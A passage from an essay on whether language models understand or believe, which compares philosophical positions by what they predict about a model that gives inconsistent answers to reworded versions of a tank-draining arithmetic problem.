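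*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor say how to evaluate it. This gap is serious because, without a definition, any success could count as a new mode of understanding, including BERT's use of the word "not" as a cue. The natural way to exclude BERT is to require that success carry over to new cases of the same task, as AlphaZero's does to new positions. But a model that fails when the question comes before the numbers may not meet that requirement either. Calling its understanding non-human doesn't excuse the failure, although a different mode of understanding may well have different weak points.

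### Mastery of form and use in the world

Mahowald and colleagues (2024) instead distinguish two kinds of competence within language use. Formal competence is mastery of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use the language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people have in mind. The two are separable in people. Some patients with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic and play chess.

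In their view, language models had become very good at formal competence, while their functional abilities were patchy and often depended on extra training or outside tools. Mitchell and Krakauer used the distinction more bluntly, saying that models lacked the conceptual understanding that functional competence requires.

The claim about form has held up well, as the results on subject-verb agreement that Millière and Buckner review suggest. The claim about function no longer describes the leading models, which match or surpass people on many tests of logic, mathematics and reasoning about other minds. Coding agents also use language to complete long tasks. The remark about extra training has held up better, since much of this progress came from training models on problems with checkable answers and from giving them tools. Strong models are still somewhat patchy, and fail some very simple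 questions.

Confusion by form complicates the distinction between formal and functional competence. The model that answered 16 presumably did so in perfect English, so the error looks functional. But mastering a language's form includes knowing which differences in form don't matter. Someone who has mastered it ought to see that "How long does the tank take to empty if it holds 120 litres?" means the same as a version with the clauses reversed. If the model failed because of the order of the clauses, its formal competence was less complete than its fluent replies suggested, and fluency was the wrong way to measure it.

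### What to expect of a fifth wording

The positions explain the wrong answer about the tank differently, and most of them suggest something about when the next answer will be right.

| Position | Why the fourth answer was wrong | When a right fifth answer is likelier than 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-belief | The wording lay outside the consistent core, or the model slipped | The model is consistent on similar problems |
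| One agent per conversation | A different agent gave the answer | Earlier conversations don't tell us, strictly speaking |
| One stable goal | The model mistook what the user wanted | The wording makes the user's wish plain |
| Modest inflationism | The right internal state was missing or had no effect | The state is present and has its usual effects |
| In-between believing | The model's dispositions are mixed | The wording resembles those that reliably work |
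| Several modes of understanding | The wording was unlike familiar text | The wording is close to familiar text |
| Formal and functional competence | The model misread the sentence or misjudged the situation | The sentence is easy to parse and the situation is simple |

Some of these differences are only verbal. Quasi-belief and interpretivism share a definition, so the model's answer to a fifth wording couldn't favour one over the other. Chalmers and Schwitzgebel also disagree little here. Given the same record, both would expect the model to do well on wordings like those it has handled before. Chalmers would say that the model quasi-believes the answer within a certain range, and Schwitzgebel that it is in between believing and not believing it. They differ about whether conscious experience is part of what we are describing, but testing the model on another sum won't settle that.

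Modest inflationism differs in substance, because two models can give the same four answers for different reasons. Suppose that in one model the internal state for "15 minutes" formed in all four conversations, but a habit late in the network replaced it once. In the other, the state never formed when the question came first. If a fifth wording again puts the question first but doesn't trigger the habit, we should expect the first model to succeed and the second to fail. Researchers who can read the state could also predict the answer before the model gives it, which nobody can do from the four answers alone.

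Mitchell and Krakauer's view and that of Mahowald and colleagues also lead to different expectations. Suppose the fifth wording is a grammatical but very unusual sentence, such as an overly literal translation from Finnish. A model that depends on closeness to familiar text should be at risk of getting it wrong, while one that has mastered English grammar should cope if the situation is still just a leaking tank. A long story in stock exam phrasing, with the two quantities several paragraphs apart, should be easier for a model that relies on familiar patterns than for one that is good at grammar but poor at keeping track of a situation.

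The idea that each conversation creates a separate agent is the weakest. Taken strictly, it gives us no reason to expect four agents' answers to help us predict a fifth's. Yet anyone betting on the fifth answer would want to know the first four, and Smolin and Wilder found that answers from one line of reasoning help predict answers from another. If the agents are alike because they share a network, as a defender could argue, then we are making predictions about the network, and we still have to explain why its answers change with the wording.
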